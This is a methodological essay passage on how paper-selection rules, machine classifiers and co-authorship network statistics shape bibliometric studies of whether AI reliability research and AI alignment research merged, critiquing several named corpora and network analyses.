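Selecting papers by a fixed phrase could make the two fields seem to be merging even if reliability researchers had only borrowed the vocabulary of alignment. More of their papers would enter the corpus each year, along with any links they had to alignment papers. The meaning of "safety" may also have changed. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the term has expanded to include matters such as mental wellbeing, with both benefits and costs. If it was already expanding before 2019, the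 same phrase would collect a different mixture of papers at the end of the period than at the start.

The search also produces an odd ranking of contributors. In Azmi and colleagues' results, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has 25 publications, the same number as the entire University of Oxford. DeepMind has 7 in thirty years, although Riedel and Deibel name it as one of the four largest contributors to technical safety research. A phrase search favours people who use the phrase, and many technical papers on alignment can discuss rewards or human feedback without using it.

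Another approach is to search topic by topic. Adversarial robustness is easy to find this way, because hardly anyone outside the subject writes about "adversarial examples". Alignment is much harder, because biologists align sequences and engineers align images, so the search needs extra words to exclude their papers. One set of Scopus queries accepted "value alignment" or "alignment problem" only in records that also contained both "artificial" and "ethics". For corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, the same set required the word "risk" as well. Rules like these easily admit the robustness paper from 2018, but they could exclude a technical paper on learning rewards from human feedback because it never mentions ethics.

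Most of those queries also searched every field of the Scopus record, including the reference list, so a paper could qualify by citing something with the right words in its title. That may be acceptable for a rough count, but it would spoil a study of citations, since some papers would be in the corpus because of the same citations the study counts.

Verification is hard to search for. Hardware engineers verify chips and banks verify identities, while papers on verifying neural networks may use "certification" or "provable robustness" instead. A query narrow enough to exclude chip verification would probably miss much of the relevant work. If the searcher leaves the topic out, the resulting network will contain no evidence of whether verification researchers joined other groups.

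Precision is the share of a query's results that are on topic, which searchers can estimate by reading a sample. A query with high precision can still miss most of a field, and two queries with the same precision can distort the results by very different amounts. In the invented network with 900 ties within reliability, 80 within alignment and 20 across the two, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.12. Suppose that a search also brings in 100 ties among people who belong to neither field, so that about 91% of the ties are genuine. The ratio stays at 0.12 if the extra ties are labelled as reliability, but drops to 0.06 if they are labelled as alignment, which makes the fields appear twice as far apart. The precision of the alignment part therefore matters more than a single figure for the whole corpus.

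### Judging why the authors wrote a paper

Riedel and Deibel chose papers on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, without relying on a fixed phrase. They included a paper if this concern directly motivated it and its contents added something substantial to the subject. They excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without that concern.

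Riedel and Deibel mention adversarial examples as a case in point. They say that most of that work comes from an interest in capabilities or near-term safety, and that including all of it would swamp the database. The 2018 paper is therefore excluded, even though its topic fits their description of technical safety research, which includes robustness and verification. A nearly identical paper could be included if its authors had been thinking about transformative AI.

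This rule probably comes closest to the community that alignment researchers themselves would recognise. But it depends on the authors' motives, which Riedel and Deibel don't require a paper to state. They want to avoid penalising people who leave transformative AI out of a paper for the sake of appearances, and they accept that judging motive is "inherently subjective". When a paper doesn't state its motive, whoever classifies it is likely to go by who wrote it. A robustness paper may then count as alignment research only because its author is well known in alignment circles. A network built on such decisions already reflects the authors' social connections through the choice of papers.

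The rule can also make the fields look closer than they are. Suppose that in the invented network it removes all but 30 of the 900 ties within reliability research, and keeps the 80 within alignment and the 20 across. Cross ties now make up 20 of 130, against an expected share of about 0.43. The ratio triples to 0.36 without any new joint papers, because the rule has removed people who had no contact with alignment.

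Riedel and Deibel limited most of their analysis to about 360 items that 17 organisations with a safety focus produced between 2016 and 2020. They thought their coverage of about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, was too patchy to support counts. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author worked there or if the paper acknowledged funding from it. A university group could therefore appear to be part of the alignment field because the Future of Life Institute had paid for its research. That would sometimes be fair, but a grant is a much weaker tie than a joint paper.

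They also made a matrix of collaboration between organisations, with the safety organisations as its rows and columns. It can show whether alignment organisations worked with each other, but it wasn't meant to show whether they worked with reliability researchers. If the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had written a paper with the Stanford group behind *Reluplex*, the matrix would omit that collaboration because it has no row for Stanford.

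Even the direction of a trend can depend on such limits. In Riedel and Deibel's database, the number of conventional technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The total from all organisations fell from 92 to 82, but with blog posts included it rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers and warned against reading much into it, since they had probably missed many papers from 2020 and had collected blog posts haphazardly.

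Borderline papers are a particular problem for citation counts. Work on interpretability or self-driving cars has a wider audience than work on corrigibility, and Riedel and Deibel note that it can dominate a list of the most cited papers. A few decisions about which borderline papers to include might therefore determine most of the citations in a corpus. Riedel and Deibel's library has a separate tag for ambiguous papers, so an analyst could calculate every figure with and without them and distrust any conclusion that changed.

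### Peer-reviewed research and the claim of engineering roots

The account of AI safety as a continuation of older engineering also depends on which papers were selected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in November 2023. Their search returned 2,666 papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and one of a long list of general words such as "model" or "data". They found 117 more by snowball sampling, following citations outwards from 11 influential papers that included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

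They then read the 2,783 papers and dropped those that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The search finds the 2018 robustness paper. Whether the paper is then included may depend on its remark about road signs, which a reader could take either as stating a need for safe algorithms or as a routine opening. Without the remark, the paper would probably be excluded. The search would have missed the paper if it had used only the term "deep neural networks" and never "machine learning".

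Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the surviving papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite their own code or bypass their reward signal. A map of terms that often appeared together had four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that very few of the papers dealt explicitly with human extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

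Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their case for engineering roots on these results. For example, safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, and research on noisy data resembles reliability engineering. The corpus shows that there is a large body of reliability research and that much of it is unrelated to extinction, but it is weaker evidence of where the field came from. They searched for words beginning with "robust", so robustness to noise was likely to rank first. The supervised learning cluster includes methods such as support vector machines and random forests, and a statistician making a random forest handle outliers may not have thought of the work as "AI safety". Similar methods don't show common descent either, since that would require evidence of who trained whom and who cited whom.

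Restricting the sample to peer-reviewed work skews it in the same direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central places for discussing AI safety in certain communities, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. A sample without those forums will contain little of the writing on extinction that appears there.

One of their observations bears more directly on merging. They report that earlier research on training safer agents mainly responded to technical problems in reinforcement learning, while recent studies explicitly try to match machines' rewards with human goals. This could mean that reliability researchers took up alignment problems, that new authors entered the topic, or that existing authors began introducing the same algorithms in a different way. They don't date the change, and their sample runs to 2023,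 so it may have happened mostly after 2019.

### Classification by machine

A program can apply a rule to far more papers than a team could read. Researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. They gave the model each paper's title and abstract, and it assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

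Only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 went into the safety class, or 0.3%, compared with 999 of 11,979 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2019 figure can't include more than a small part of the work on adversarial examples. The single ICLR workshop whose papers Krakovna counted had 14 on that subject in 2019, and the three main conferences must have had many more. Most of these evidently went into the class that covers reliability, or into general capabilities. The 2018 paper falls just before the period, but it would very likely have gone into one of those two classes as well.

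The model included some robustness papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject within the safety class between 2020 and 2022, when the class had between 26 and 48 papers a year. Presumably these were the robustness papers whose abstracts sounded most like safety research. If so, the classification has the same weakness as a phrase search, in a subtler form. Some of the increase up to 2026 must be new research, but some may come from authors who now describe their work in words the model associates with safety, and we can't separate the two using titles and abstracts alone.

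ETO's classifier is based on a much broader definition, under which AI safety research is work to make systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. The centre's staff labelled articles according to this definition, used keywords and other rough rules to label a larger set, and then trained the classifier on that larger set. The definition lists adversarial examples and verification alongside alignment with human values, so the robustness paper would normally count, though an emphasis on benchmark scores would weigh against it.

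ETO's definition normally excludes research agendas. Applied strictly, it would remove *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and perhaps Leike and colleagues' paper on reward modelling, which sets out a research programme. Both discuss reliability and alignment problems together, so a study without them would miss some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields. ETO describes its figures as estimates and warns that people with a narrower idea of safety may have a different set of papers in mind.

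| Rule | Does the 2018 robustness paper count? | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords (Azmi and colleagues) | No | One of the phrases in the abstract |
| Search for "adversarial examples" | Yes | Another name for the altered images |
| Concern about transformative AI (Riedel and Deibel) | No | Authors with a known interest in the subject |
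| Word search, then a stated need for safe AI (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh) | Probably | An abstract and introduction with nothing about accidents |
| Language model reading conference abstracts | Probably not | An abstract about misaligned or much more capable systems |
| Trained classifier with a broad definition (ETO) | Probably | Heavy emphasis on benchmark scores |

The paper's experiments are the same in every row. An author might make most of the changes in the last column shortly before a deadline, perhaps to please a reviewer or a funder.

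### Research that databases miss

Much alignment research never reached the usual databases, so a rule for selecting papers from them cannot include it. Of the 358 web items in Riedel and Deibel's collection, 106 came from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. Riedel and Deibel did not choose these posts systematically, so the counts are a poor measure of how much the forums produced. Google Scholar has no citation counts for such posts, so a citation study that relied on it would miss them even if they had influenced many people's thinking.

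Some work was not published. According to Riedel and Deibel, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute no longer published its research by default by 2020, and the only papers from the institute that they could list for that year had first been released as preprints several years earlier. A count of papers accepted at the main conferences also leaves out workshop papers. For 2019, such a count would have missed all 35 papers from the ICLR workshop that mixed the two fields.

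Dates cause a smaller problem. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by the year it first appeared, but switch to the publication year once a journal or conference accepts it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper, was available by 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper. A joint paper from the middle of the period could likewise move to a later year or out of the period altogether. Publication delays would then make contact between the fields seem to start later than it did.

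According to Transformer's report, some alignment researchers stayed away from academic venues partly because publishing there is slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years feel they can't wait. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia usually gave him three reasons for staying away: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

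These reasons were given after the period, and not all of them applied between 2014 and 2019. Competition between AI companies was less intense before 2020, and according to Transformer, the companies tightened control over publications in about 2022. The lack of respect goes back further. Krueger told Transformer that most academics had regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, which would have made university venues less inviting throughout the period.

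Alignment researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to are unlikely to have many co-authors in reliability research. If they also don't publish in academic venues, a database of peer-reviewed work will leave out the most isolated part of alignment research and keep the part with the most outside contact. Joint papers with university groups seem especially likely to be included, because academics need publications for their careers.

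The invented network shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that peer-reviewed papers include only a quarter of the 80 ties within alignment but three-quarters of the 20 cross ties. The counts are then 900, 20 and 15, and the ratio rises from its true value of 0.12 to 0.28. If three-quarters of the cross ties had been missing too, the ratio would have been 0.11, close to the true value. Missing papers therefore distort the ratio little when they remove the same share of alignment ties and cross ties, but there is good reason to think that they did not do so here.

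Using the forums instead would create the opposite problem. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. If the rules were similar in 2018 and 2019, a verification researcher who had written a relevant conference paper would have been unlikely to appear there. A corpus drawn from the forum would then show a separate community partly because of the forum's admission rules.

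Some studies remove authors as well as papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) dropped everyone with only one paper in its data, because including them made the network too sparse to analyse. This left 4,564 people, or 22%. But the same rule would exclude an alignment researcher with dozens of forum posts and one conference paper, or a student whose first publication joined the two fields.

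### Harm reduction as a definition

A better definition may not settle which papers to count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simplest definition of safety research, the aim of reducing harms from AI, although it fits poorly with how the field works in practice. Philosophers distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides what they do, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that many safety researchers would accept the simple definition while acting on a narrower one.

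They consider two narrower definitions of the field. One restricts it to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, with that discipline's methods. Under the first, a historian's corpus would leave out most robustness research from 2014 to 2019, including the paper about road signs. Under the second, it would include that paper but leave out theoretical work such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and so miss some of the roots of alignment research.

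Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the simple definition. The first is that it explains why adversarial robustness, interpretability and training on human preferences are all central to AI safety. They say that none of these has a deep connection to catastrophe in particular, but that all of them share the aim of reducing harm with philosophical work on power-seeking machines. The second is that a field that sets priorities by expected harm reduction should prevent more harm than one that ignores certain dangers or methods from the outset. They answer the worry that this would take attention away from catastrophes by saying that work on catastrophes would keep its place wherever it was the best way to reduce harm.

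These arguments are about what people should mean by AI safety now, so they fit badly with a question about how two communities behaved in the past. The first argument starts from the fact that robustness is a central topic in AI safety, but a study of 2014 to 2019 should test whether it became central because the fields merged. If the definition covers both reliability and alignment from the start, their papers form one field in 2014 as well as in 2019, and the study cannot detect a merger.

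The definition also requires guessing at motives. Some people studied adversarial examples because they feared accidents, and others because they were puzzled that a network could mistake a panda for a gibbon. The second group's papers might reduce harm just as much, but that would not have been their aim. A historian would have to distinguish the two groups using only a few opening sentences from each paper.

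Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that two papers might contain much the same experiments while only one presents its results as a contribution to the safety of future systems. In practice, they say, the researchers who do this are those who already believe that such systems are the main concern. A study could therefore choose reliability papers by topic alone, regardless of motive, and record separately whether each one mentions advanced AI. If such mentions spread mainly among people who had alignment co-authors, that would fit recruitment or exchange through a few intermediaries. If they spread just as fast among people who had none, borrowed vocabulary would be a more likely explanation.

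## What co-authorship networks show

Two recent projects come close to a co-authorship network of reliability and alignment research. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students at Columbia University, maps 200 well-known AI safety papers but doesn't separate reliability from alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures the ties between AI safety and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. A study of 2014 to 2019 would use much the same methods, and several results from both projects depend as much on the method as on who wrote with whom.

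### From author lists to a network

Building a co-authorship network requires deciding which names in the author lists refer to the same person. If a program treats a surname with an accent and the same surname without one as different, it splits one researcher into two and may remove a real link between fields. Merging two people who share a name probably does more damage. If one Wei Zhang verifies neural networks and another works on reward learning, many of the paths between the fields will seem to run through a single author who doesn't exist. One check is to build the network twice, first matching only surnames and initials, which merges too many people, and then matching full names, which splits too many. A result that appears in both versions is unlikely to be caused by name-matching errors.

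The analyst then decides how much each tie between co-authors should count. A paper with 50 authors produces 1,225 ties, as many as 1,225 papers with two authors each, although most of those 50 people may hardly have worked together. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Mark Newman built networks from four databases of physics, biomedical and computer science papers and weighted the ties to represent how close two co-authors were. His formula gives each tie from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), so one author's ties from one paper add up to 1. The Columbia students use 1/√(n − 1) and call it Newman's weighting, but it is a much weaker correction. This table gives the total weight a single paper adds to the network under each rule.

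| Authors on the paper | Every tie counts as 1 | Weight 1/√(n − 1) | Weight 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 175 | 25 |

Suppose that P, Q and R write a reliability paper, S and T write an alignment paper, and R and S write a third paper together. The five resulting ties are P–Q, P–R, Q–R, S–T and R–S. If P, Q and R are labelled "reliability" and S and T are labelled "alignment", four of the five ties, or 80%, are within a group. Network researchers also call this share *homophily*.

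Two other measures use shortest paths. The first is the number of pairs within a chosen number of steps of each other. P can reach T in three steps, through R and S, so a limit of two steps would exclude that pair. The second is betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other people that pass through a given person. R is an intermediate point on the shortest path for four of the six pairs with one person from each field. Without R, P and Q would have no route to the alignment researchers.

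These numbers mean little without a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows the result expected by chance. One kind keeps every tie in place and shuffles the labels. Three reliability labels and two alignment labels can be assigned to five people in ten ways, which on average put 40% of the ties within a group. Only the actual arrangement reaches 80%, so the probability of getting such a high figure by chance is 1 in 10. With only five people, this is weak evidence of a division. Real networks have too many possible arrangements to list, so researchers shuffle the labels about a thousand times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

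The other kind keeps the labels and rewires the ties. The analyst picks two ties, say P–Q and S–T, and swaps their ends to get P–S and Q–T. Everyone still has the same number of co-authors, but three of the five ties now cross between fields, up from one. After thousands of swaps, any pattern that remains is due to some people having more co-authors than others. The swaps also break up the groups that papers create. P, Q and R were all tied to one another because they shared a paper, and the rewired network no longer has that triangle. Because of this, almost any co-authorship network will differ from its rewired copies, even if field has no effect on who works with whom.

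### The Columbia network

Anna Thieser and a fellow student wanted their corpus to represent what people in AI safety regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers and found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They checked the list against four other sources: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, recommended reading from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's Harvard syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The corpus contains 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

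More than 95% of the authors are in a single connected component, which the students say suggests "a generally densely connected community". Academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it. A second network links institutions, and one component contains 95.6% of them. Each tie in this network has a weight of ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from the two institutions. A paper with five authors from each gets a weight of ln 26, or about 3.3, while a paper with nine authors from one and one from the other gets ln 10, or about 2.3.

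Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of the 200 papers than any other institution, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners also score highly. The students conclude that the companies' research is fairly insular and that AI safety looks "less like a unified field and more like a trading zone". They apply Galison's idea, which he used for theorists and experimenters, to universities, companies and non-profits. Collaboration between these institutions is little evidence of how the two kinds of research relate, since a reliability researcher and an alignment researcher may both be academics.

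The large component is weak evidence of a united field, because the students chose the papers as one field's canon. Searching for papers by prominent researchers tends to add papers by people who are already in the network. Just 23 people could also connect all 200 papers if each appeared on ten of them, and the other 1,800 or so authors would then be connected simply because they had co-written one of the papers. A canon is especially likely to contain such people, since having several well-known papers is part of what makes a researcher prominent. A paper that shared no authors with the rest, such as a university group's verification paper that appears on no alignment reading list, would have been less likely to enter the corpus.

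The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the network of institutions. Assortativity measures whether institutions that are similar in some property tend to have ties with each other, and a value near zero means that the property makes little difference. The post doesn't specify the property. If it is the type of institution, then ties between different types, such as a company and a university, are about 91% as common as they would be by chance, since Newman's coefficient equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected ties between types. That would support the idea that cross-sector collaboration holds the field together, but it would be hard to reconcile with the students' description of "dense, same-type clusters".

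If the property is the number of partners, the figure only means that well-connected institutions tend slightly to work with each other. *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018) reports that Newman found positive values of this kind among authors in every scientific field he examined. A small positive value among institutions would then be unremarkable and would not indicate whether AI safety is one field.

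They found that fewer than 10% of authors in the corpus have more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group makes up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness, the people who do the most to connect the network. Most of them moved between academia and industry in mid-career. Few were graduate students who published at a university and then took a job elsewhere. If the same was true from 2014 to 2019, a few people who changed employers could account for much of the contact between reliability and alignment research.

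Part of this pattern is automatic, though. An author with only one paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of zero, because that person's co-authors are all directly tied to each other. Such an author also can't show a change of affiliation between papers. Nonzero betweenness and a change of affiliation therefore both require at least two papers, so they would tend to occur in the same people even if changing jobs did nothing to connect anyone.

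Judging by the percentages, this appears to matter a lot. If the group above the 75th percentile were a quarter of the 1,815 authors, it would have about 454 people, and 60% of them would be about 272. But fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. Both of the students' percentages can be right only if so many authors tie at zero that the group above the 75th percentile has about 300 people at most. The fair comparison is between authors who have several papers and changed affiliation and authors who have just as many papers and stayed where they were.

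One reader of the post thought 200 papers was very few and asked whether the students had included all the papers from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety and had contributed to about 185 papers on its own. The reader estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. The reader also suggested that the programmes could explain why universities seemed so central, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this was possible, since fellows may also list their graduate school as an affiliation, and said they would check how often that happened.

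Another reader suggested being much less selective and comparing the results. The students planned to do this eventually, but had avoided keywords at first because they worried that these would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Both concerns are reasonable. A keyword search might well have brought in robustness researchers who have never read an alignment paper, but their ties to alignment researchers, or lack of them, would help show whether the two fields merged.

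A third commenter, josh l, called for citation analysis and said the corpus rested on an unstated rule of including what LessWrong, the Berkeley centre, Hendrycks and Barak treat as canon. About 5,000 papers cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, far more than the corpus contained. Thieser answered that every purposive sample reflects the opinions of whoever selects it. The students had considered citations but could not find a convincing way to allow for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and a citation is more ambiguous than a joint paper. They also hoped to add a comparison, perhaps with research on AI capabilities or another technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain. Without one, it is impossible to know whether AI safety depends on its intermediaries more than other fields do.

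The students promised a follow-up post with a revised network after a month of feedback, but Thieser had not posted one by May 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up is the abstract of an August 2026 sociology conference paper. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* again uses a "purposive corpus" and concludes that people with hybrid credentials "stitch together" universities and companies. The abstract contains no figures, so it doesn't show whether the result holds in a larger corpus.

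### Ties between AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller's study is more relevant to the question because it divides researchers into two groups and counts the ties between them. But the papers are from 2020 to 2025, and the groups are AI safety and AI ethics, which covers topics such as bias, privacy and accountability. The safety group includes both reliability and alignment, with "formal verification" and "distributional shift" on the same keyword list as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking". A paper by a verification researcher and an alignment researcher would count as a tie within safety, so the results can't show whether reliability and alignment research had merged.

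The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. A search for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords narrowed these to 11,831, and a language model then kept 6,442 based on their titles and abstracts. The second filter was needed because many of the keyword matches were irrelevant. In a test on 225 hand-sorted papers, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others. The ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others.

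Two people checked a sample of 120 of the language model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report that the two checkers had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.925. But the checkers agreed on 111 of the 120 examples, which is exactly 0.925, so this looks like the uncorrected rate of agreement, and kappa would be lower. The model agreed with each checker slightly over 90% of the time, which is still good.

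Each paper then received a score equal to the number of safety keywords it matched divided by its total number of matches. Papers scoring 1 were classed as purely safety, those scoring 0 as purely ethics, and those in between as mixed. Each author's score was calculated in the same way from all of their papers. After authors with only one paper were excluded, 4,564 remained.

In this network, 83.1% of ties were within a group. Among ties that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because each cross-group tie counts against both groups' percentages but only once in the total.

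If 73.5% of the ties involving safety researchers are internal, the other 26.5% are cross ties between safety and ethics, so there are 2.77 internal safety ties for each cross tie (0.735 ÷ 0.265). For ethics, where 68.2% of ties are internal, there are 2.14 (0.682 ÷ 0.318). Together that is 4.92 internal ties for each cross tie (with rounding), so 83.1% of all ties are within groups (4.92 ÷ 5.92). Out of every 1,000 ties, about 469 are within safety, 362 are within ethics and 169 are between the two.

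Roytburg and Miller did not publish the observed-to-expected ratio, but it can be calculated from these numbers. Safety researchers hold 2 × 469 + 169 = 1,107 of the 2,000 tie-ends, or 55%, and ethics researchers hold the other 45%. If field made no difference, about 49% of ties would cross between the groups. The observed share is 16.9%, which gives a ratio of about 0.34, so safety and ethics researchers wrote together roughly a third as often as they would have if field made no difference. Newman's data give a similar ratio, 0.38, for race among couples in San Francisco.

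Researchers who don't write together may still share interests. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found different concerns in some areas but a significant overlap in others, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller accept that the themes overlap and conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They may be right, but their network shows only that researchers in the two fields wrote together less often than chance would predict, not why.

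### The mixed authors

Of the repeat authors, 51% are mixed, 27% are purely safety and 22% are purely ethics. The large mixed group is the main difficulty for the view that there were two separate camps. It also appears to conflict with the statement that over four in five collaborations were between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

It is also impossible under the study's own labels. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because a shared paper would make at least one of them mixed. If the network contained only purely safety and purely ethics authors, all its ties would be within a group. The 16.9% of ties that cross must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they classified these people, but the arithmetic above strongly suggests that they assigned each one to safety or ethics. It uses only those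 two groups and reproduces their overall figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, both for the full network and for every version from which they removed prominent authors. They may have put authors with scores above one-half in safety and the rest in ethics, in which case one keyword could change the group of someone who worked equally on both.

The 51% share of mixed authors may be too high, however, because it includes an unknown number of people who have never worked on safety in the ordinary sense. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper that contains "AI transparency" would match both lists. The safety list also includes "validation" and "testing", which are common words in papers about any kind of machine learning, so a fairness researcher who writes about testing a method could be counted as mixed.

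The labels are also circular, since they come from the same papers as the ties. In a hypothetical network, half of all papers are on safety and half are on ethics, everyone joins three papers regardless of topic, and each person's label is the field of most of their papers. If two people share one safety paper, each gets the safety label if at least one of their other two papers is also on safety, which has a probability of 3/4. They therefore have the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Shuffled labels would put only 50% of ties within a group. With thousands of authors the difference would be highly significant, and a researcher might conclude that the network was divided even though nobody in it preferred either field.

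The observed 83.1% is well above 62.5%, so there is probably a real division between safety and ethics. But the ratio of 0.34 is likely to exaggerate it, since the ratio in the imaginary world would be 0.75 when the true answer is 1. People who write several papers together share even more of the evidence for their labels, which makes exaggeration more likely. An analyst studying reliability and alignment could avoid the problem by labelling each person using only papers that did not involve the co-author in question.

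This effect may also explain part of the change Roytburg and Miller found when they removed the best-connected authors. The share of ties within groups rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after they removed 100 people, to 89.7% after 200, and to 90.7% after 400, about 9% of the network. They attribute this to the loss of bridges. But the best-connected authors also tend to have the most papers, and a single paper has little influence on the label of someone who has written many. In the imaginary world, the share would fall from 62.5% to 57% if everyone had five papers instead of three. Removing prolific people leaves those whose labels depend most on the papers they share, and that alone would raise the share.

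### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that a handful of people hold the two communities together. They found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors pass through the top 1% of authors, about 46 people. With shuffled labels, the share is 52.9%, only about five percentage points lower. Most of the concentration is therefore there no matter who works on what, because some researchers have far more co-authors than others and many paths of every kind run through them. With rewired ties, the share falls to 38.3%, but rewiring also breaks up the groups of co-authors that make certain people hard to avoid.

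Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports a similar pattern in much larger networks. Most of the paths between a typical author and everyone else go through just one or two of that author's collaborators. Steven Strogatz named this effect "funneling". Heavy reliance on a few people is therefore normal in scientific collaboration, and it would be evidence of exchange through intermediaries only if it were stronger between the fields than within them.

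They also tested how removing the most connected authors affected the network. The next table gives the share of paths between safety and ethics that pass through the top 5% of authors.

| Authors removed | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After Roytburg and Miller removed 200 people, connectivity had fallen less in the real network (42%) than in the null models with shuffled labels (45%) or rewired ties (76%). They nevertheless write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network.

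The measure is also a poor test of fragility. It gives the share of surviving paths that run through top authors, so a fall may only mean that more of those paths run through less prominent people. The share for the top 1% drops to zero after the removal of 100 authors, which the study treats as a collapse, but it also drops to zero in both null models, because a path can't pass through someone who is no longer in the network. A better test would count how many safety and ethics researchers could still reach each other after the removals.

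In the study's complete network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. The share of ties that cross between the groups is also 16.9%, but that is a separate measure. The appendix gives the equivalent figures for same-field pairs.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
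| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to reach a safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers were hard to reach from either field, perhaps because they worked in smaller or more scattered teams. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs was only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. The evidence of separation is clearer at three steps, where an ethics researcher and a safety researcher were less likely to be connected than two ethics researchers or two safety researchers.

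The figure of 21.5% for shuffled labels is puzzlingly high. Shuffling two labels among the same people should give roughly the average for all pairs, which has to lie between the lowest and highest figures in the five-step row. With the study's numbers of purely safety and purely ethics authors, that average is between 18% and 19%. It would reach 21.5% only if safety researchers made up more than four-fifths of the network. More likely, the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to people who had been mixed. Those authors probably have more papers and co-authors, so they are easier to reach. If so, only about a third of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% reflects distance between the two fields. The rest would come from specialists of both kinds being less connected than generalists.

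### Applying the method to 2014 to 2019

The published version of Roytburg and Miller's paper links to their code and data, so someone could divide the safety keywords into reliability and alignment and rerun the analysis. The result would mostly describe recent years, however, because only 510 of the papers are from 2020, compared with 1,871 from 2024. All six years are also in a single network, which can't show whether the two groups were moving together or apart. A study of merging would need a separate network for each year or two, and the early years might have too few alignment papers for that.

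Excluding people with one paper would then be a bigger problem. Comparing the full list with the repeat authors shows that Roytburg and Miller dropped about 87% of the purely safety authors and 86% of the purely ethics authors, but only 39% of the mixed ones. This made the remaining network look more mixed than the population it came from. Keeping the one-paper authors would not have fully solved this, because someone with a single paper takes that paper's label and automatically matches nearly everyone else who wrote it.

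For 2014 to 2019, the exclusion would also remove many of the newcomers whose choice of field is one of the best signs of a merger. An analyst could keep these people in the network but leave them out of the ratio, and record separately which field each newcomer's first co-authors came from.

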